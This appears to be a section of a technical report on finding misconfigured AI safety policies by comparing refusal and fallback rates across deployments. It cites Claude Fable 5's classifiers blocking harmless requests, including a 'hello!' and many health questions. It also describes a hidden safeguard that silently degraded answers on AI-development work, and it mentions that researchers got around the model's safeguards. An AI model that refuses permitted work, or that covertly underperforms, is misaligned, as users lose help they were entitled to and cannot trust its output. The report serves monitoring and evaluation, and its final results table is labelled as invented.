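Deployment A is a made-up example, but real AI systems have also worked for most users while failing constantly for a few. Three incidents have enough published figures to show what a comparison across deployments would have found. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 redirected many harmless requests to a weaker model. In August and September 2025, a routing fault degraded some of Claude's answers. Also in 2025, several companies running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model produced large numbers of malformed tool calls.

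### Claude Fable 5's fallbacks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

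Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of essentially every session on the account of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In one of these sessions, the only input was "hello!", and the session contained no files, repository content or tool calls at that point. Famulare filed this as issue 66657 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, and Claburn (2026) quoted the issue in The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

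Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, adds that this happened in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request, such as its own instructions, tool descriptions and the names of connected tool servers. One of Famulare's servers was called `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`.

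The explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* confirms that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent 120 multiple-choice exam questions through Claude Code, and the classifier blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Code's standard instructions were therefore not enough to cause a block in that set-up, which suggests that the cause was something particular to Famulare's account. It could have been the server names, or a saved memory that mentioned disease. Disconnecting the servers one at a time and sending "hello!" again would help to show which.

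Other measurements fall between Anthropic's average and Famulare's experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports fallbacks on nearly half of ordinary health questions.

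| Measured by | Unit | Share redirected or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | About 8% |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% (43 of 120) |
| Adiniaev and colleagues | Consumer health questions | 48.6% (243 of 500) |
| Famulare | First turns of sessions on one account | Essentially all |

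These figures are compatible because they cover different requests and use different units. Anthropic's figure counts a session once if any request in it falls back. If a session contained five health questions, each with an independent 48.6% chance of a fallback, the chance of at least one would be 96%. The gap between people asking about health and the average user may therefore have been wider than the table suggests. The overall rate could still be low, because if 2% of sessions were about health and every one had a fallback, they would add only two percentage points to it.

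### One classifier, very different rates

Adiniaev and colleagues took the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from a public collection of 3,173 health searches. They entered each one once into a new chat between 9 and 12 June. The rate depended strongly on the subject:

| Subject | Questions | Redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 89% |
| Pregnancy and reproduction | 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
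| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27% |
| Mental health | 19 | 26% |

Some of these groups are small, so their exact order is uncertain. Even so, a cancer charity and a counselling service could have had very different fallback rates with the same model and classifier and no custom settings. If an analyst compared each with all other deployments, the charity would look misconfigured. If the analyst adjusted for subject, both could look normal.

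The wording of a question also seemed to affect whether it was redirected. Fable 5 redirected 63% of questions about how serious a condition was or how it would develop, but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It redirected a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but answered when asked about high blood pressure instead. Adiniaev and colleagues caution that these are different medical questions, so the pair doesn't prove that wording alone made the difference.

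Questions that begin with the same word tend to be of the same type, so alphabetical order is not random. Questions about severity and prognosis made up 32% of the sample but 13% of the full collection. The researchers used direct standardization to match the full collection's mix, which gave a rate of 48.8% when weighted by question type and 47.5% when weighted by subject. The unusual sample therefore doesn't explain the high rate.

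The study measured redirection but did not record whether Opus 4.8 went on to answer, so redirected users may still have received an answer. In 21 cases, a safety check cut Fable 5 off partway through an answer, which could be worse for a patient than a redirection. The researchers also gave the questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 19% of them. It answered 90% of the questions that Fable 5 had redirected, and most of those it declined were ones that Fable 5 had not redirected. A company that switched between the two models could therefore block a similar number of questions but dissatisfy different users.

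Blocks were similarly concentrated in the exam-question test. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, and none of the 15 on computer security. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions. Both results can be right if the classifier allows questions about textbook knowledge but blocks requests to carry out an attack or find a weakness. Combining the two sets of questions into one "cybersecurity" baseline would give a refusal rate that is too high for the first set and too low for the second.

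### Deliberate strictness

Most of the health fallbacks were intentional. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous requests can look like ordinary medical research, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

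Anthropic used the same approach for cybersecurity. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

A redirected question about cancer was therefore not a sign of misconfiguration, because Anthropic owned the policy and intended the redirection. The fallback on "Hello!" was almost certainly a classifier error, even by Anthropic's own aims, since the greeting is not a biology query under any reasonable definition. Nobody at Famulare's institute had chosen a wrong setting in either case, so an administrator would have found no mistake in the local configuration.

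Users disagreed about whether the strictness was worthwhile. Osmani, a software engineer, considered the classifier's purpose reasonable but found it too imprecise after it redirected "What is a cell?" and work on a statistics calculator for drug trials. In Fortune (2026), Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall. In the same article, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, said Fable 5 was considerably better than almost every other public model. People whose work rarely touches biology or security could use the model with almost no interference from the classifiers.

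### What a comparison would have shown

A comparison across accounts would have quickly singled out Famulare's. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, the probability of six in a row would be 0.05^6, or about 1.6 in 100 million. Such a run is more likely if the true rate varies between accounts. If the rates followed a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, which also has a mean of 5%, the probability would be about 4.5 in 100,000. That would still be only about 45 accounts in a million, few enough for a provider to examine.

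Whether the comparison triggered an alert would have depended on the peer group. Other disease-modelling institutes probably connect tools with similar names, so a baseline drawn only from them might have been close to 100%. Comparing the institute with all research organisations would have been more useful.

Even with a good baseline, hospitals and biology departments would have been near the top of the same list because of a policy working as Anthropic intended. Grouping fallbacks by type of request separates these cases from Famulare's, since greetings should almost never cause a fallback. Sending a fixed, automated "hello!" with each deployment's usual tools connected can also separate them, because Fable 5 should always answer it.

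### A safeguard that left no refusals

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. When it detected work on developing advanced AI models, it made the model less effective without refusing or announcing a fallback. Claburn reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1).

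Comparing refusal rates would not have revealed this, because every affected request still received an answer. Only comparing results, such as the share of coding tasks that passed their tests, could have done so. An organisation would also have had little reason to suspect the policy rather than the difficulty of its own work.

Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and work around, so the company could aim it more narrowly. After two days of criticism, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

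### Later changes to the classifiers

Fable 5's first configuration lasted four days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

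In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the same reduction applied to the 500 health questions, their fallback rate would drop from 48.6% to about 7%. The drop could be larger, because Anthropic aimed the change at everyday health and educational questions and kept most blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

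These updates would have moved denial rates in opposite directions without any customer changing a setting. A software company's rate could have risen in July, and a medical school's could have fallen in August. An analyst comparing these rates with a June baseline might have looked for a new fault at the software company and assumed somebody had loosened the medical school's policy.

On its help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work and advises against using either model for professional biology research. Biology requests now fall back to Claude Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. A high rate of biology fallbacks in a deployment that only answers patients' questions is therefore stronger evidence of a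 problem now than it was in June.

### Claude's misrouted requests in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse without blocking anything. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse.

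| Where and when | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted |
|---|---|
| At the start, from 5 August | 0.8% |
| In the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
| On Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% |
| On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, 27 August to 16 September | Under 0.0004% |

Nearly all the damage was therefore to Anthropic's own service, and customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were almost unaffected. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one misrouted request. This could happen even if only a small share of requests were misrouted. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, a person who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one.

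However, the requests were not independent, because later requests in a conversation usually went to the same server as the earlier ones. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Two other faults began on 25 August. A misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A separate change triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the hardware, which sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the behaviour also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

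Users noticed before Anthropic's tests did. They began to complain in early August, but the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. It gave several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test.
- The evaluations were noisy, so a small fall in quality looked like chance.
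- Each fault had different symptoms and different rates on each platform.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred.

Anthropic also failed to connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with the traffic change made that day, because the change had seemed routine.

None of these faults would have changed a denial rate. Comparing failure rates could have revealed them, but only with the right groups. Suppose that 5% of tasks normally fail, but 10% fail on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 5.04%, and detecting that rise would take about 4.6 million tasks by the sample-size formula used for the alarm threshold. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate is 5.8%, and detection would take about 12,000 tasks. If engineers instead compared the two groups of servers, 10% against 5%, they would need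 only about 340 tasks from the wrong servers.

Defining deployments by customer is not always most useful. The misrouting fault depended on which server handled a request, and the other two faults did not affect the outside platforms. Sending the same test prompts to Anthropic's own service and to Bedrock every day could have revealed a difference that looked random in individual customers' complaints.

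Anthropic stated that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the problems to the three faults alone, none of which was a deliberate restriction. Willison (2025) praised the detailed explanation but thought the episode had damaged the company's reputation for reliability. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September and to all of Bedrock by 18 September, so some servers may have had the fix up to two weeks before others.

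### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Kimi models, so anyone can run them, and many companies sell access. After users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools unreliably on some of these services, Moonshot began sending the same 4,000 requests to each service and comparing the results with its own. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures.

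Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that follow the required format, so one minus this figure is a failure rate. Trigger similarity measures whether a service calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service does. Precision is the share of the outside service's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the outside service also made. The similarity, called an F1 score, is

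2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect score is unrealistic because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the average score was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 80%, a simple threshold based on measured chance variation. The November 2025 results for one version, K2-0905, included the following.

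| Service or program | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Across all 14 outside services and programs, about 13% of tool calls were invalid, compared with 28% at Together and none at Moonshot. Checking validity alone was not enough, because Groq's calls were all valid even though it often called a tool where Moonshot's service did not, or failed to call one where Moonshot's did.

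Every service received identical requests, so differences between users could not explain the results. Moonshot also compared each service with a working reference instead of the group's average, which mattered because so many services had the same problem. Six of the 14 had a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%. The lowest score was about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, so Envoy's default limit of 1.9 would have flagged none of them.

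A service's result for one model did not reliably predict its result for the next. In tests on the same day, DeepInfra produced 100% valid calls with K2-0905 and 87% with K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. An analyst who had approved DeepInfra based on the older model would have missed the problem.

### What the vLLM developers found

vLLM is open-source software for running language models. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes tracing the failures of K2-0905. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls in that round of the test, and vLLM produced 218. Three incompatibilities were responsible:

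1. Before a model can answer, software has to convert the conversation into one long text, using a template. vLLM omitted a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and never called a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which Moonshot's template then printed into the conversation as if it were text.
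3. vLLM's parser expected tool-call identifiers in one exact format. When an older message contained a different format, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM discarded a call that was otherwise correct.

As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Moonshot's had not declared the omitted setting. Moonshot fixed its template files, so part of the fault had been in its release rather than with the companies running it. Moonshot's own service had avoided the identifier problem by quietly renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

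The failure rate is a misleading measure of the repair because it doubled, from 12% to 24%, while the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007. vLLM made 248 tool calls before the repair, of which 30 were invalid, and 1,325 afterwards, of which 318 were invalid. Most of the calls lost before the repair never became attempts, so they were missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Someone monitoring only failures might have reversed the fix.

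Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools the user had not offered in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Missing enforcement may also explain why several other services had similar schema accuracy, since Moonshot advised all of them to add it.

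### Later Kimi models

The differences continued with newer models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, reports that many complaints about poor test scores came from wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next word. Moonshot's service now enforces the correct values for models that reason before answering, but further tests still found "widespread" differences between its own service and others.

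Moonshot expanded its comparison to six tests, each designed to detect a particular type of fault. They include image reading, long mathematical answers and programming. Long answers, for example, can reveal the effects of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and money. The full set takes about 15 hours on two large servers, so a small customer is unlikely to run it every day. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard, and it gives other companies early access to new models so they can find faults before their customers do.

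Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to the same models, but the vLLM investigation is independent evidence that at least some of the differences are real. Some customers suspect that providers are deliberately saving money as well as making mistakes. The operator of Glama, an AI gateway, said on Hacker News that Glama had removed all outside providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". A provider that knowingly uses less precise weights would not consider this a misconfiguration, but its customers may not be getting the model they think they are paying for.

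Another Hacker News user complained that, on Amazon Bedrock, an estimated 20% to 30% of attempts by Kimi K2 and K2.5 to call a tool ended the conversation with no output. The estimate is unconfirmed, but if it is right, a log of tool calls would show no denial or failure for those attempts. An operator could detect the shortfall by sending the same requests to Bedrock and to Moonshot's service and comparing the number of tool calls.

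## How well comparison with peers finds misconfigurations, and how to test a monitor

Apparently no one has published a test of how well comparing denial rates across deployments finds misconfigured AI policies. The closest evidence comes from tools for ordinary computers, file servers, office doors and cloud services. Some of these tools compare settings, such as the entries in a configuration database, and others compare outcomes, such as which requests a system allowed. A denial-rate monitor compares outcomes, so the experiments on outcomes are more relevant, but comparing settings can find some faults that barely show up in denial rates.

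### Comparing settings

Wang, Platt and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure*, describe a Microsoft tool that compares a faulty PC's settings with those of other PCs. The user repeats the action that fails, and the tool records every entry that the program reads from the Windows Registry, where Windows keeps most of its settings. It then estimates the probability that each entry is the cause:

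(*N* + *c*) / (*N* + *c* × *t* + *c* × *m* × (*t* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of other PCs, *m* is the number of them with the same value as the faulty PC, and *t* is the number of suspect entries. The entry can take *c* different values, counting each value found on the other PCs and one more for any value they lack. An entry is suspicious if the other PCs share a value and the faulty PC has a different one. If nearly every PC has its own value, as with a list of recently visited websites, *c* is large and a difference is weak evidence of a misconfiguration.

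Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 20 real faults, using settings from 87 PCs. Half of the faults had more than 1,000 suspect entries. The tool ranked the true cause first in 12 cases and between second and sixteenth in seven. It could not help with the last fault, which was in a browser toolbar, because only two of the other PCs had the toolbar and both had the same fault.

Adding more PCs did not always improve the ranking. In one case, the true cause ranked about eighth on average with five randomly chosen PCs, but sixteenth with all 87, five of which shared the fault.

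In all 20 cases a user had already noticed the problem, so the result of 12 in 20 is not a detection rate. For an AI fleet, the method would be most useful after an alarm, to decide which setting to check first. Suppose a deployment has 399 peers and 16 suspect settings, and is the only one whose block list omits `"$defaults"`. The formula gives that setting a 93% probability of being the cause. Deployment A's fault was a trusted list that still named the old code host. Every company's trusted list is different, so the formula gives A's list only a 12% probability of being the cause.

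Denial rates, by contrast, reveal faults that add denials more readily than faults that remove them. A's fault caused 39 extra denials in 300 pushes, which is easy to see. Omitting `"$defaults"` from a block list lowers the denial rate, and a monitor may need data from thousands of attempts to detect the drop.

*Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, 2010) describes a tool that compares people's access rights. It looks for groups whose members nearly all have the same access and reports the exceptions. For example, if everyone in human resources and one person in facilities can open a folder, the tool suggests that the one person may not need access. It takes the groups from a separate source, such as email lists. Administrators and owners then judged each report.

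| Access rights checked | Source of the groups | Reports | Real faults | Deliberate exceptions | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | Email lists | 19 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal web pages | Email lists | 16 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Email lists | Management groups | 51 | 12 | 5 | 34 |

The share of reports that were real ranged from 95% to 24%. Das and colleagues attribute the many wrong reports in the last comparison to the management groups, which were few and rigid. The choice of peer group could affect a denial-rate monitor about as much.

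To find out what the tool had missed on the file server, Das and colleagues asked the owners of 276 folders to check who had access, which took two days. The check revealed five more faults, so the tool had found 18 of 23, or 78%. It missed two because it could not read a private email list. It missed the other three partly because each fault affected two people in a group of three, so the faulty access looked normal.

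Ten of the 18 faults gave people too much access. The tool could find these faults even if nobody had misused the access, whereas a denial-rate monitor can detect a missing block only from what the AI system attempts.

### Comparing outcomes

Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, used logs from an office building where 29 people opened 25 doors with their phones, making 10,911 attempts in all. Software searched the log for patterns such as "people who open this office also open the lab". If someone fitted the pattern but had never opened the lab, the software predicted that they should have access.

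The researchers replayed the log one attempt at a time, so each prediction used only earlier data. They also asked the people in charge of each door whom they would be willing to let in. The software predicted 58% of the permissions that these people intended but had not yet set up. Acting on its predictions would have prevented 43% of the delays in which someone waited at a door for a permission. About 75% of the correct predictions came more than a day before the person tried the door.

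Bauer and colleagues chose the software's parameters using results from this same log, so the software might do worse on other logs. It also learns only from successful attempts to open doors and predicts only missing permissions, so it can't find a policy that allows too much.

*Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents P-DIFF, which learns which requests a system allows from its log and reports a possible policy change when a later result contradicts what it has learned. P-DIFF compares a system with its own past, not with peers. The researchers tested it on Wikipedia using a record of real changes to page protection. For four other systems, they kept the real requests but invented a policy, changed it at random times, and replaced the logged results with those the policy would have produced.

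| Log | Policy changes | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, real changes | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Four other systems, invented changes | 74 | 68 | 6 | 12 |

Most of the missed changes affected things that people rarely requested. P-DIFF also raised false alarms when it generalised from too little data. In one case, the data contained only denials for two files in a folder, so P-DIFF inferred that the whole folder was inaccessible. When someone opened a third file, which had always been accessible, P-DIFF reported a change.

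These figures count policy changes, whether intentional or not. An administrator still has to decide which changes were mistakes, so the test doesn't show how many reports would lead to a repair.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf, which monitors software rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud, assessed more than 1,200 regional rollouts of the services that handle customers' requests to create or change virtual machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faults, so it caught 37 of 39 known faults, or 95%. Li and colleagues give a higher figure of 99.8%, which appears to be the share of all rollouts in which Gandalf did not miss a fault. The true detection rate could be below 95%, because the count of missed faults includes only those that someone noticed.

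Gandalf missed one of the two faults because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty service reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. A denial log that doesn't record which rule blocked each action would have a similar weakness. Gandalf also relied heavily on engineers, who can weight each type of error by importance. When Li and colleagues removed these weights for new types of error, the share of faults it caught fell by 73%.

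The measure closest to a denial rate is the block rate at Sift, a fraud-prevention company whose customers use scores from its machine-learning models to accept or block transactions. Gurnov (2020), in *Watchtower*, explains that a new model could pass Sift's internal tests and still raise one customer's block rate. Sift's monitor compares each customer's block and acceptance rates with that customer's own past rates. In its first month, it found a mistake in how one customer had connected to Sift, a poorly calibrated model that Sift had not yet released, a severe fraud attack and the effects of advertising campaigns. Gurnov doesn't report how many faults the monitor missed or how many of its alarms were false, so the article shows that such a monitor can find real faults but not how reliably it does so.

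### What carries over to AI systems

The experiments suggest that comparison with peers works best when most peers are configured correctly and the action is common. Both conditions should matter for AI systems too, but AI systems differ from these earlier ones in ways that make misconfigurations harder to detect.

Software can easily tell when two people request the same door or web address, because each has a fixed identity. People give AI systems instructions in free text, and two requests to "clean up the repo" can lead to different actions. Logging the action and its destination makes these requests somewhat easier to compare. The earlier results are therefore a better guide to denied pushes and emails than to refusals of free-text requests.

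P-DIFF also assumes that the same request gets the same result until someone changes the policy. An AI classifier can allow a push once and deny the same push the next time. If it wrongly denies 1% of routine pushes, 300 routine pushes will produce about three denials. A tool with P-DIFF's assumption could report three policy changes when nobody had changed anything. A monitor for AI systems has to compare denial rates instead of single results, which takes many more attempts.

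Models also retry after denials, so a different policy would have produced a different log. Bauer and colleagues could replay their log because they assumed that people would try the same doors whatever the software predicted.

Finally, most AI deployments have few close peers. Wang and colleagues' tool ranked several causes first with only five other PCs for comparison, because PCs tend to have the same settings. In their sample, 87% of Registry entries had only one value. Denial rates differ even between working deployments, so an analyst needs enough peers to measure the usual spread. If rates roughly follow a normal curve, a standard deviation estimated from seven peers is typically off by about 30%, compared with 3.5% for 400.

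The closest published experiment on AI agents tests a learned policy in one application at a time. In *AGENTGUARDIAN*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 ordinary runs each of a research assistant and an IT support agent. From these, their software learned which tools each agent normally uses, in what order and with what inputs, and then blocked anything else. On new runs, it wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate ones and missed 2 of 20 violations. Both error rates are 10%, but the test was small, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 19% for wrongful rejections and from 3% to 30% for missed violations.

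The experiment also shows that the choice of model can strongly affect a denial rate. In six other legitimate runs, the policy flagged mistakes by the model, such as invented file names. Abaev and colleagues did not count these as wrongful rejections. When they repeated the test with a smaller model, the number of such runs rose to 37.

### Replaying past incidents

So little evidence has been published that a team has to test its monitor on its own logs. Such testing is uncommon even for simpler systems. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* notes that administrators often leave access settings untested or check them by hand.

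The easiest test is to run the monitor on logs from past incidents and see when it would have raised an alarm. Sift tunes its monitor on known anomalies in this way. For each date in the replay, the baseline and the labels should use only data that existed by then. Suppose A's company added the new code host to its register of domains only after the incident. A replay with today's register would label those pushes as routine and make the fault easier to find than it was at the time.

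The replay should also include attacks, model updates and new customers, because these may trigger alarms when no policy is faulty. Past incidents are still a biased sample, because they include only faults that somebody noticed, and users complain about denials far more than about missing blocks. A monitor could therefore find every known incident and still miss most policies that allow too much.

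### Seeding known faults

Seeding means adding known faults to copies of real logs. It lets the team choose how large the faults are and which way they change the denial rate:

1. Copy several months of logs, and choose a deployment and a start date at random.
2. Choose a realistic fault, such as a missing trusted destination or a block list without `"$defaults"`.
3. Run the faulty policy on the recorded requests, without carrying out any actions, and put its decisions in the copy.
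4. Add the retries that new denials would have caused, and remove retries of actions that the faulty policy allows.
5. Run the monitor on the copy, and record whether and when it raises an alarm for that deployment and action.
6. Repeat with faults that affect different shares of attempts, in both large and small deployments.

If the log doesn't contain the text of the requests, the team can change the recorded decisions directly. Raising the denial rate from 2% to 10% in 300 pushes takes 24 more denials. Choosing 24 pushes to the same destination is better than choosing 24 at random, because a real fault usually affects related requests. Related denials often come from a few sessions, so their number varies more from week to week than it would if they were random.

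Retries are the hardest part to imitate. The team can introduce the fault in an isolated test deployment, run typical tasks and count how often the model retries. Errors in this estimate matter less if the monitor merges retries before it calculates the rate.

The test data shouldn't depend on the monitor's assumptions. Xiang and colleagues started from a random policy because P-DIFF could too easily have relearned a policy produced by another learning algorithm. Similarly, if a team generates artificial denial rates from a beta-binomial model, a monitor based on the same model will look more accurate than it would on real data. The team should also choose its thresholds on earlier logs and test them on later ones. Xiang and colleagues used the first 70% of each log's time span for learning and the rest for testing.

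### Counting false alarms

The team counts false alarms by running the monitor on unaltered logs from periods when the team believes every policy was working. These periods should include a model release, a holiday and the arrival of a large customer, since such events can cause false alarms. Somebody should investigate each alarm before counting it as false, because the monitor may have detected a fault nobody knew about.

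A short test can't show that false alarms are rare. If the monitor raises none in 12 weeks, the true rate could still be as high as one every four weeks, at 95% confidence.

### A test with invented results

The following counts are invented. A team seeds six kinds of fault, each into 40 deployments with 300 pushes a week and a normal denial rate of 2%. It runs two weekly tests for four weeks, one comparing each deployment with its peers and one comparing it with its own past.

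| Seeded fault | Found by comparison with peers | Median delay with peers | Found by comparison with own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate rises to 6% | 0 of 40 | Over 4 weeks | 40 of 40 |
| Denial rate rises to 8% | 12 of 40 | Over 4 weeks | 40 of 40 |
| Denial rate rises to 10% | 36 of 40 | 2 weeks | 40 of 40 |
| Denial rate rises to 15% | 40 of 40 | 1 week | 40 of 40 |
| Denial rate is 15% from installation | 40 of 40 | 1 week | 0 of 40 |
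| Denial rate falls to 0% | 0 of 40 | Over 4 weeks | 0 of 40 |

In this example, comparison with peers is useful mainly for faults that have existed since installation. For a new fault that raises the rate to 6% or 8%, comparing a deployment with its own past works much better. Without the last column, the team might have credited comparison with peers for faults that a simpler test would also have found.

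The median delay includes faults that the monitor missed, which count as taking longer than the four-week test. At 8%, counting only the 12 faults that the monitor found would have made it look fast, even though it missed most of the faults.

Neither test detected that denials had stopped, because each used only one week of data at a time. Combining the four weeks would give 1,200 pushes without a denial. That is practically impossible at the normal denial rate of 2%, so comparison with the deployment's own past would detect the fault. Comparison with peers would still miss it, because some working deployments have very low denial rates.

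Suppose comparison with peers also raised five false alarms in 12 fault-free weeks across the fleet. It found 128 of the 240 seeded faults, so 96% of its 133 alarms were real. That figure is misleading because the team added far more faults than a real fleet would have. With ten faults a year in the same proportions, the monitor would find about five and raise about 22 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be real.

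The detection rates are uncertain too. Finding 36 of 40 faults gives a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 96%. If the team had put all 40 faults into copies of logs from the same five deployments, the true uncertainty would be larger, because the results would depend heavily on what was unusual about those five.
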